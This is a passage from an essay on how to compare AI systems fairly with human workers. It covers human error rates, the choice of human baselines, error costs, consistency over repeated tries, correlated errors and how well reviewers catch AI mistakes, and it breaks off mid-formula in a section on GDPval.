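The rule about equal tools is hard to apply in practice. If a test of memory asks when a battle took place and the AI can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Burnell and colleagues leave such cases to be settled test by test. In March 2026 they thought existing benchmarks had large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so nobody could yet draw a full profile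 of any system.

### How often people get things wrong

How often people err depends heavily on the task. Much of the research on human error concerns routine office tasks. Panko (2016) explains in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that researchers in different fields found in the 1980s that people err at nearly the same rate on tasks of similar difficulty. For simple but not trivial actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code, people usually get between 1% and 5% wrong.

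| Task | Who did it, and how | Share wrong or missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a line of program code | Programmers at work, in four large sets of data | 1.9% to 3.7% | Panko |
| Filling in a spreadsheet cell | 967 people working alone in laboratory studies | 3.9% | Panko |
| Spotting a spelling error | Proofreaders, simple errors | 19% missed | Panko |
| Spotting a spelling error | Proofreaders, more complex errors | 34% missed | Panko |
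| Finding errors in a spreadsheet | More than 1,000 people in nine experiments | 40% missed | Panko |
| Finding errors in program code | One inspector working alone | 60% to 80% missed | Panko |

Spreadsheets used at work may have somewhat lower error rates than those made in laboratory studies. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an examination of 50 spreadsheets from organizations including a bank, a college and two consulting companies. The examination found errors in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas.

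A rate of 2% or 4% sounds harmless, but small errors add up when one step depends on another. If each cell has a probability p of being wrong, and a total depends on n cells, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

assuming the errors are independent. With p = 3.9% and a chain of 25 cells, the chance is 63%. With 100 cells it is 98%, and even at the lower rate of 1.79% it is 84%. Panko lists 85 working spreadsheets that auditors and researchers inspected intensively, often for several days each. They found errors in 94% of them.

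The human error rate for spreadsheets could correctly be given as 1.79%, 3.9% or 94%, depending on whether someone counts formulas or files. A person who gets 96% of cells right would finish only about 2% of spreadsheets without an error if each had 100 cells in a chain. An AI that finishes 80% of those spreadsheets without an error may still look unreliable next to that person if its success rate per file is compared with the person's success rate per cell.

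People are much worse at catching errors than at avoiding them, which matters wherever a person checks a machine's work. If a reviewer catches 60% of ClaimReader's 40 errors and adds none, 16 remain. The same reviewer would reduce the clerks' 60 errors to 24.

Stress and inexperience raise error rates, though perhaps less than one would expect. Panko reproduces estimates by Swain and Guttman for tasks that require diagnosis and keeping track of several things. Under moderately high stress, experienced workers make five times as many errors as normal, and people with less than six months in the job make ten times as many. The two groups err equally often when stress is at its best level and they follow a set procedure. Very low stress doubles the error rate for both groups, presumably because bored people stop paying attention.

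Experience may make no measurable difference to error rates. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) describes an experiment with three groups: undergraduates, business students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

These are mostly tasks that everyone tested knew how to do, and the errors were slips, omissions and lapses of logic. The reference group matters much more when a task depends on knowledge. Someone who has used spreadsheets for 20 years may mistype a number as often as a student does, but a person who reads no Portuguese can't translate a Portuguese lease, even without stress.

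Experts also often get hard questions in their own field wrong. According to Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, experts with PhD-level training in the relevant field correctly answered 65% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be difficult. Their score rises to 74% if mistakes they later recognized are discounted. Anyone who assumes experts would score 100% will badly underrate a system that scores 80%.

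### Why drivers look so much more reliable

How often people err depends heavily on the task. Someone who gets one spreadsheet cell in 25 wrong may drive for a lifetime without killing anyone. A 2022 essay, *Humans are very reliable agents*, estimates about one US road death per 100 million miles driven. If drivers make 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. The lowest error rate in Panko's range, one in 100 actions, is 100 million times that.

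The essay gives these as rough numbers, and the comparison is less stark than it appears because Panko counted errors of any kind, while the essay counts deaths. Drivers make mistakes all the time, as commenters on the essay pointed out, but they can usually correct a mistake before it does any damage, for example by steering back when they drift toward the next lane. An error in a spreadsheet stays there until somebody finds it.

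The death rate is also low partly because engineers have spent a century making drivers' mistakes less deadly, with features such as crash barriers and seat belts. Another commenter made the same point about surgery, which used to kill far more patients. Surgeons became more reliable as their tools, training and procedures improved, and a surgeon without these would be a poor standard for comparison.

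Human reliability therefore varies by many orders of magnitude, depending on the task and on what people count as a failure. ClaimReader's 4% error rate is lower than the clerks', but a 4% rate of fatal crashes per trip would be disastrous. Comparing a self-driving car with human drivers requires counting the same events over the same distance on similar roads, as Waymo tries to do with injury crashes. A reader can't tell from a statement like "the AI is 99.9% accurate" whether the AI is better or worse than a person.

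### Newcomers to the software

How researchers test people can change how an AI compares with them, even when the AI's score stays the same. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 226 tasks in office software. The 136 simple tasks included picking a date from a calendar. The 90 complex ones included copying data between programs and filing expense reports in imitations of business software such as SAP, Salesforce and Workday. People who had never used these applications completed 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones.

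Cristescu and colleagues attribute the newcomers' many failures on complex tasks mostly to causes other than lack of ability. The newcomers had to learn unfamiliar software as they went. Some tasks took more than 150 steps, and one mistake could invalidate the whole attempt. People also had to type some results in JSON, a format meant for computer programs in which a missing comma can spoil the answer. Office workers rarely have to do that, so some of these failures were caused by the test rather than the work itself.

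The newcomers' average of 61.2% matches the unweighted average of their scores on seven groups of tasks. They got every task right in the group that used a Kanban board, a simple tool for moving work items between columns, but averaged only about 55% on the other six groups. Each business program had just eight tasks, so one task was worth 12.5 percentage points of a person's score on that program.

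Cristescu and colleagues call 61.2% a realistic ceiling for AI systems of the time, which is strange because the figure comes from people on their first day with the software. They also cite WorkArena++, another benchmark of office tasks, on which people scored 93.9% after minimal training. The tasks differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a little practice helps a great deal.

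The best agent in the 2025 tests completed 19.4% of the complex tasks, so it lost to both kinds of worker. Today's agents are far stronger, so the choice of baseline matters more. An agent that completed 75% would easily beat the newcomers but would probably lose to people who file expense reports in that software every week. Comparing agents with newcomers is fair for a company about to adopt new software but misleading if its staff have used the software for years.

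### Physicians without a search engine

A 2025 Microsoft study made the AI look better in a different way. Margondai and colleagues report that a diagnostic system built from AI models correctly diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks unusual ones, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use search engines or consult colleagues.

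Banning search is reasonable if the aim is to learn how well physicians diagnose from what they already know. The journal had published the cases, so a physician with a search engine might have found the answer instead of working it out.

But in practice, a general practitioner who is puzzled by a rare disease looks things up, asks a colleague or refers the patient to a specialist. The 20% doesn't measure how often that process fails, and it certainly doesn't mean that physicians misdiagnose four in five ordinary patients. The AI's lead of 60 points or more may well be large enough that some of it would remain in a fairer test. Measuring how much would require a test that allowed physicians their usual help, with some protection against looking up the answers.

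### The best of several experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a much higher bar. It measures "experimental research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. A person or an AI model proposes experiments on an AI research problem, and a separate AI agent writes the code and runs them without being told whether it is working for a person or a model. People and models get the same limits on time and computing power.

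Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two per task, and paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. They used the *best* expert attempt at each task as the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 exceeded it, reaching comparable results with 2.3 times less computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Counting only the best attempt among several experts can make the human score much higher. Suppose each expert passes 60% of tasks, and their failures are independent. Two experts both fail a given task with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one passes 84% of the time. With three experts, the figure is 93.6%. An AI that passes 70% would do better than a typical expert but worse than the best attempt from two.

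This calculation assumes that the experts succeed and fail independently, but some tasks are hard for everybody, so a second expert usually helps less. If both experts always failed the same tasks, the better of two would still score 60%. TasteVal also uses a continuous score instead of a pass mark, so the percentages only illustrate the method. The same effect appears in ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle was solved by at least two people although the average person tested scored about 60%.

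Jaffe and Sherburn averaged each model's result over six runs but kept only the best human attempt. This put the models at a disadvantage, which makes Opus 5.5's lead over an ordinary expert more convincing. But the models also had an advantage, because the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, as many researchers now do at work.

The bar also leaves out cost. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, about 32 times as much as a run with Opus 5.5, which cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn think models could do significantly better with the same budget as the experts. Whether to compare them at equal computing power or equal spending depends on which of the two is scarce.

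The best of several experts is the right bar if an employer would really hire several people and could tell whose work was best. In TasteVal, a scoring program identifies the best work. But an insurer that gave every claim to two clerks would often get two different answers and have no program to determine which was right.

### The careful and competent driver

Another way to set a higher standard is to exclude people who do the task badly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety standard on "careful and competent" human drivers rather than the average driver. The average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while reading their phones, and these drivers cause far more than their share of crashes.

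Suppose 100 drivers all cover the same distance. Ninety are careful and cause one crash per million miles, while ten are often drunk or tired and cause eleven. The average for all 100 is two crashes per million miles. A self-driving car that causes 1.5 is safer than the average but less safe than nine drivers in ten.

Commenters on *Humans are very reliable agents* disagreed about which drivers a self-driving car should be compared with. One wanted the car to match a well-rested, attentive driver, because the average driver could be drunk. Another replied that the average is the right comparison if robots replace everybody. In the example, replacing all 100 drivers would cut crashes by a quarter, and a law that kept the car off the road until it matched the careful drivers would lead to avoidable crashes.

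The second commenter also saw that this reply is weak because new cars don't replace every driver at once, so their effect on safety depends on who switches. If only careful drivers buy the self-driving car, their crashes rise from 1 to 1.5 per million miles and the roads get more dangerous. Robotaxis mostly replace taxi drivers, who are probably sober, but if they are cheap enough, they may also carry people who would otherwise have driven drunk.

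I would defend the British standard as a precaution while nobody knows which drivers will switch to self-driving cars. It also protects careful drivers who switch, who could fairly object to a car that is safer than a drunk driver but not safer than they are. Its downside grows if the worst drivers turn out to be the most eager customers.

### What a fair baseline has to state

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reporting what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, but its requirements for human baselines would suit almost any comparison. Under the standard, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions, including what resources participants could use, and any differences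 between the human and AI tests.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also calls for a reason if the human result is neither an average nor the same kind of figure as the AI's. Under that rule, TasteVal would have to justify comparing the best human attempt with a model's average. Jaffe and Sherburn could say they wanted a strong baseline, which is a good reason as long as readers know it. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment.

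To make the result useful at work, I would also report how much time people had and what they were paid, since rushed or bored people make more errors. I would give the spread of their scores as well as the average, and define what counts as one error, because a rate per cell and a rate per spreadsheet can differ by a factor of 25 or more.

A fair statement for the insurance company might read as follows. Twelve of the insurer's clerks split 1,000 old claims and decided them at their normal pace, with their usual software. They made 60 errors, judged against decisions that senior reviewers had settled beforehand, and individual error rates ranged from 2% to 11%. ClaimReader decided each of the same claims once, with nobody checking its work, and made 40 errors.

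The statement should also include the uncertainty in the difference. If we treat the two counts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for ClaimReader's two-point lead runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points, so the system could be barely better than the company's clerks or make far fewer errors. Testing 4,000 claims instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval to roughly 1 to 3 points if the error rates stayed the same.

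## Why equal error rates can hide different errors

A comparison like the insurer's, with 60 errors for the clerks and 40 for ClaimReader, gives every error the same weight. But an unnecessary assessor visit wastes an afternoon, while refusing a valid claim for a flooded home may leave a family living with relatives for months. The company might also prefer one set of 40 errors to another because it can predict them better, they don't all come in the same week, or someone catches more of them before the letters go out.

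### What the errors cost

One way to compare errors of different sizes is to work out the expected loss, which is the average cost of errors per task:

L = Σ p(i) · c(i), summed over every kind of error i.

Here p(i) is the probability that a task ends in an error of kind i, and c(i) is what one such error costs.

Suppose an importer's clerk gets 5% of customs declarations wrong. Most of these errors cost $20 to correct, but 1% of them lead to a loss of $2,000. An AI gets only 3% of declarations wrong, but 10% of its errors lead to a $2,000 loss.

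| | Clerk | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 3% |
| Share of errors that cost $2,000 | 1% | 10% |
| Average cost of an error | $39.80 | $218 |
| Expected loss per declaration | $1.99 | $6.54 |
| Price of the work per declaration | $30 | $1 |
| Total cost per declaration | $31.99 | $7.54 |

The AI makes fewer errors, but they cost the importer more than three times as much. The AI is still cheaper overall, because its work costs $29 less per declaration and its errors cost only $4.55 more. It remains cheaper until the large loss reaches about $11,800. These figures include only the importer's money. If a large error delays a hospital's medicine at the border, most of the harm falls on people whose losses the table doesn't include.

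Large errors are also hard to measure because they are rare. In this example, the clerk makes one large error in about 2,000 declarations, so a trial of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. Even if the AI made no large errors in 1,000 declarations, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would cost $6 per declaration, more than the clerk's total expected loss. A company would need a much longer trial, or records of what past errors had cost.

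Some benchmarks account for the severity of errors. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, a submission with one material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A law firm would probably find that score more useful than one that gave partial credit for the rest of the document.

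### Twenty scripts from one model

Most benchmarks only count wrong answers. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured how large a model's errors were by entering it in a statistics contest from 2016. The American Causal Inference Conference asked each team to write a single program that would estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets, which the teams couldn't see. The organizers simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Teams of PhD-level statisticians submitted nine entries.

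Perrett and colleagues gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions 20 times and ran the resulting scripts on all the datasets. They measured each script's typical error in standard deviations of the outcome. For scale, statisticians call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

| Number of scripts | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Did not run |
| 8 | Errors comparable to those of mid-ranking entries in the contest |
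| 4 | Ran, but did worse than the experts generally did |
| 1 | Typical error of about 3 standard deviations |
| 2 | Typical errors of about 1,200 and 2,600 standard deviations |
| 2 | Typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations |

A benchmark that only marked scripts as acceptable or not would have given the model about 8 out of 20 and counted an error of 3 standard deviations the same as one of 100 billion. The experts used a wide variety of methods, but their errors were very similar.

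An error's size can be a poor guide to the harm it does. Any analyst would discard an effect of 100 billion standard deviations, and the three scripts that didn't run would only require another attempt. The four mediocre scripts might do more harm, because someone could believe their results. Perrett and colleagues doubt that human checking is reliable, and cite a leading law firm that filed documents referring to invented cases.

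They also found a likely cause of the worst errors. The eight good scripts used a published software package that people had written and tested. The scripts with extreme errors tried to program a different method from scratch and made subtle conceptual mistakes, such as reweighting the data incorrectly. An employer could avoid many of these mistakes by requiring the tested package.

The study covers one model, now several generations old, on one task, so it can't show how often today's models fail this badly. The comparison was also somewhat harsh on the model. Each team entered a program it was willing to be judged on, while all 20 of the model's attempts counted, including three that a test run would have exposed.

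### Being right every time

A company that tried Codex 5.2 once on this task would have had a 40% chance of getting a good script, and might then have concluded that the model was reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents a benchmark designed to expose this kind of inconsistency. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

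The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family given several tries, so they mostly had the ability but performed inconsistently. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and those errors matter less to a company whose AI only reads text.

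Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore makes models look worse than a random set of easy questions would. We also shouldn't expect people to be perfectly consistent. Someone who slips at random on 2% of easy questions will get four in a row right 92% of the time, and 16 in a row only 72% of the time.

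People can be much less consistent than that when a task calls for judgment. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites experiments from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers gave identical exams marks dozens of points apart. In a more recent study, 28 graders of computing assignments hardly agreed with one another despite sharing a rubric, and they were inconsistent even when they marked the same work a second time.

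Models can be far more consistent. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three models each marked the same 165 assignments five times. Claude kept 98% of them in the same grade band every time, Gemini 99% and GPT 87%. A student might reasonably prefer a marker whose marks don't change from day to day. But a model that gives a bad essay the same undeserved mark five times is also consistent in this sense. Kelly and colleagues' stricter definition also requires the answers to be correct.

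It also matters how the failures are spread across questions. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts at AA-AnalystAgent, a test of answering questions from real spreadsheets and reports. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%. If the average was 62.5%, the model failed the remaining questions every time, and an employer should give those to a person. If it was 92.5%, the model missed each of them only once, and an employer could fix every error by running it five times and taking the most common answer.

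Real models tend to fall in between. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the software tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Long jobs

Small inconsistencies add up over a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps that succeed or fail independently, and one failure ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job correctly about 82% of the time (0.99^20). An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so only about 36% of the time. Someone who watched each agent do a single step would see little difference between them.

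If the 95% agent checks each step, catches four out of five of its errors and redoes those steps correctly, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and it finishes 82% of jobs instead of 36%. People also rely on checking their work, and a clerk who never reread anything would do badly at long jobs too.

To measure how AI performs on longer work, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons describe task difficulty in terms of human working time, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

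Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. So the same model can handle two-day tasks or half-day tasks, depending on how often it has to succeed.

This is roughly what compounding predicts. If a model had the same small chance of ruining the task in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. The 99% figure is only an illustration, since GPT-5's results show that failures depend on the task and not just its length. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

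Marcus objects that a graph with a 50% bar "does not address reliable performance". He is right that an employer can't use the graph to decide whether to leave a model unsupervised. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to grow similarly. If so, the 50% graph is a reasonable guide to how fast reliability is improving, though not to how reliable a model is now.

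The time horizons are uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR updated its estimates in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On a task set that included longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

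METR's human task times also leave out people's failures, because METR averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failed attempts too raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If an AI fails half of all 16-hour tasks, we therefore also need to know how many of those tasks the professionals failed.

AI agents succeed less often on a company's own work, which is less tidy than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

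Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. These figures differ from METR's 4 hours partly because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows the project may need far less time for the same task. Even so, a manager who relied on a benchmark to expect 80% success on half-day tasks could be badly disappointed.

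### Different errors on the same cases

Two judges can be equally accurate on average and still make different errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) presents an AI system that scores teaching videos and compares it with 12 experts who had teaching experience. The experts scored 12 videos on ten aspects of teaching, from 1 to 5. The AI's scores differed from the experts' consensus by 0.85 points on average, and the median expert's by 0.87.

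By that measure, the AI and the experts did equally well. But in a biology video about meiosis, the narrator said that DNA replicates at a stage when it has already replicated. The AI flagged the mistake, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the AI may have noticed something that the experts as a group had missed. However, the AI tended to judge what appeared on the screen too generously.

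Researchers use a number called error consistency to measure how far two sets of errors coincide:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

"Agreement" here means that both judges are right about a case or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often this would happen if their errors were unrelated. If one judge is right with probability a and the other with probability b, it equals ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases, and a κ of 0 means that their errors are unrelated. κ subtracts expected agreement because accurate judges agree most of the time anyway. ClaimReader and the clerks, who are right on 96% and 94% of claims, would agree on 90% of them even if their errors were unrelated.

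Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) provide a real example in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced 120 published management research papers to short pitches that gave only each paper's question and theoretical framing. The task was to identify which of four journal tiers had published each paper. They recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and also trained AI models on thousands of earlier pitches and their outcomes. On 89 pitches, the experts' votes clearly favored one tier.

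| | Experts right | Experts wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| AI wrong | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| Total | 37 | 52 | 89 |

The AI and the experts were both right or both wrong on 44 of the 89 pitches, so the observed agreement is 0.494. The AI was right on 62.9% of them and the experts on 41.6%, which gives an expected agreement of 0.629 × 0.416 + 0.371 × 0.584 = 0.478. Then

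κ = (0.494 − 0.478) / (1 − 0.478) ≈ 0.03.

So the errors were nearly unrelated. With only 89 pitches, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.17 to 0.23, which is consistent with a modest overlap but not a strong one. At least one of the two was right on 69 pitches (78%), so an editor who always knew which to believe would do much better than either.

This result calls for caution because each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and a vote that is partly luck can look unrelated to anything it is compared with. Gong and colleagues also use journal tier as a proxy for quality, so an answer counts as right if it names the tier of the journal that published the paper. An expert who thought a top journal had published a weak idea would count as wrong, perhaps unfairly.

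For the insurance company, the usefulness of having both ClaimReader and a clerk decide every claim depends on how much their errors overlap. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only two or three claims in 1,000. They will disagree on about 95, and if a senior reviewer settles those correctly, almost no errors remain. If all 40 of ClaimReader's errors are instead on claims that the clerks got wrong in the same way, its error rate is still 4%, but the two disagree on only 20 claims and 40 errors go unnoticed.

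### When everyone fails at once

Suppose 1,000 accountants at different firms apply a new tax rule, and each independently has a 2% chance of misreading it. About 20 will get it wrong, and the number will usually be between 11 and 29. Now suppose the firms all use copies of one model, which also has a 2% chance of misreading the rule, and every copy reads it the same way. The expected number of firms that get it wrong is still 20, but there is a 98% chance that none do and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do.

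Most real cases lie between these extremes. If n workers each err with probability p, and the correlation between any two workers' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

With 1,000 workers and p = 2%, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 4.4 when ρ = 0 and 140 when ρ = 1. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises it tenfold, to 44. A tax office that could easily correct 30 bad returns a year might be overwhelmed in some years, even though the average number of errors is the same.

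Correlation also makes second opinions less valuable. If three accountants each misread the rule 2% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Three copies of an AI that always fail together will be wrong 2% of the time, the same as one copy.

There is good evidence that one model tends to repeat its own errors. GPT-5 failed a third of METR's two-hour tasks on every attempt. Of the 20 scripts that Perrett and colleagues collected, 19 used one of two methods, and the same sorts of mistake recurred in those that implemented a method from scratch. None of the 20 used a method from a family that has consistently been among the best for this problem.

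Switching to another company's model may help less than it seems. Kelly and colleagues show two easy picture questions, including the one about the mugs, that several models from different companies got wrong. When Dong and colleagues replaced the Gemini model in their system with a GPT model, the new version no longer overrated visual aspects overall. But both versions overrated the videos' factual accuracy, by 0.83 points with Gemini and 0.66 with GPT.

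Gong and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of their trained models on the tiers they chose, and found a κ between 0.50 and 0.60. A similar measure for the human raters was only 0.03 to 0.05. The models were bound to be alike because they had all learned from the same records, and much of their agreement came from being right about the same pitches. But if they used the four tiers about equally often, this κ means that each pair gave the same answer on roughly 63% to 70% of pitches. No model was right on more than 59%, so each pair must have shared some wrong answers.

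People share errors too, especially if they learned from the same textbook or follow the same manual. All 12 of Dong and colleagues' experts missed the mistake about DNA. Assuming that 1,000 accountants err independently therefore favors the accountants, who may all have had the same faulty training. But their errors are still very unlikely to be as correlated as those of 1,000 identical copies.

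### Whether anyone notices

An error that somebody catches at once may do almost no harm. To see how well people catch an AI's errors, Dong and colleagues showed their 12 experts the AI's scores and reasons after the experts had scored the videos themselves. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

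The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They noticed larger errors more often, catching 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They were also somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise than undeserved criticism.

If the insurer's reviewers did equally well with ClaimReader's 1,000 decisions, they would catch about 18 of the 40 errors and object to 96 correct decisions. Only about one objection in six would be justified, and a reviewer who learned this might well stop objecting. Scoring a video is more subjective than deciding a claim, so insurance reviewers may do better. But Dong and colleagues used only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video, and real errors may be harder to spot.

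Checking is much easier if the system flags uncertainty. Suppose two models each lack the correct answer to 20 out of 100 questions. The first guesses on 60% of these, giving 12 wrong answers and flagging uncertainty on the other eight. The second guesses on only 5%, giving one wrong answer and flagging uncertainty on 19. A test that counted only correct answers would score both at 80%, but a user of the second model would more often know when to look elsewhere.

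It isn't clear that people signal doubt better than AI does. They often know when a subject is outside their expertise, but all 12 experts passed the explanation with the mistake about DNA, and only one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. People also make slips without feeling any doubt, as when a proofreader misses an error on a page she thinks she has read carefully.

AI can sometimes signal doubt well. The models that Gong and colleagues trained were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and were very accurate on the pitches they were most confident about. An editor could let such a model sort the easy cases and read the rest herself. To find out whether a particular clerk or model signals doubt better, an employer would have to ask both how confident they are in each decision and compare their answers with the results.

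### When a plain error rate is enough

Error rate and price are enough to compare a person with an AI when errors are independent, take about the same effort to fix, and are quick to check. Suppose a museum wants someone to type up 50,000 handwritten catalog cards. Misreading one card doesn't make the typist more likely to misread the next, any mistyped title takes about a minute to fix, and a curator can check a card against its photograph in seconds.

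The same museum would need to know more if some cards recorded which objects contain arsenic, because a mistake on one of those could poison somebody. It would also need to know more if the AI read one former curator's sevens as ones, because that might affect only 2% of the cards but would affect every card that curator wrote.

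## What comparisons with human workers have found

In February 2026, the best AI model on one test did at least as well as experienced professionals on 74% of tasks. On another test, the best model did at least as well as freelancers on 4% of projects. Although both tests used realistic paid work and human judges, they give very different impressions of what AI can do. Two other large comparisons use different standards. In one, workers rated AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations, and in the other, Waymo compares its driverless taxis with human drivers.

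### Blind comparisons with experienced professionals

The 74% result comes from GDPval, a test OpenAI built. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished piece of work for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to use a spreadsheet of prices to prepare a quote for a possible client. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

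For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took them over an hour. Some graders could probably still guess which work came from AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok's output occasionally gave its name.

In September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human workers. By February 2026, the best was GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% and tied 14%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI.

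The model won or tied 74% of the comparisons, which doesn't mean it failed the other 26% of tasks. Graders only judged which piece of work was better, so the model could lose with excellent work or win with poor work. If the model and the professionals were equally good and tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons, so the model would "win or tie" 57%. A score of 100% would mean never losing to an experienced professional.

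Counting each tie as half a win makes the results easier to compare, because two equals then always score 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 67% this way. GPT-5.2, with 50% wins and 21% ties, scored 60.5%, although its 71% for wins plus ties is close to GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls scores toward 50%, so the models' real lead over the professionals may be larger than measured.

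A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost.

| Rating | Share of GPT-5's losses |
|---|---|
| Better than the professional's work after all | 23% |
| Acceptable, but the professional's work was stronger | about 48% |
| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud | about 3% |

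About seven in ten of GPT-5's losses were usable work. GPT-5 failed to win about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic work made up at most about 2% of everything it produced. That rate could still be far too high for a hospital. The ratings cover only GPT-5's work, so they can't show whether professionals produce fewer bad pieces.

GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs, for example, contained stray black squares. When told to inspect its files before submitting them, it stopped producing the squares and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. An employer who tried the model without that instruction would have underrated it.

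Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by letting the model try first. The expected time per task is

T = M + R + (1 − w) · H,

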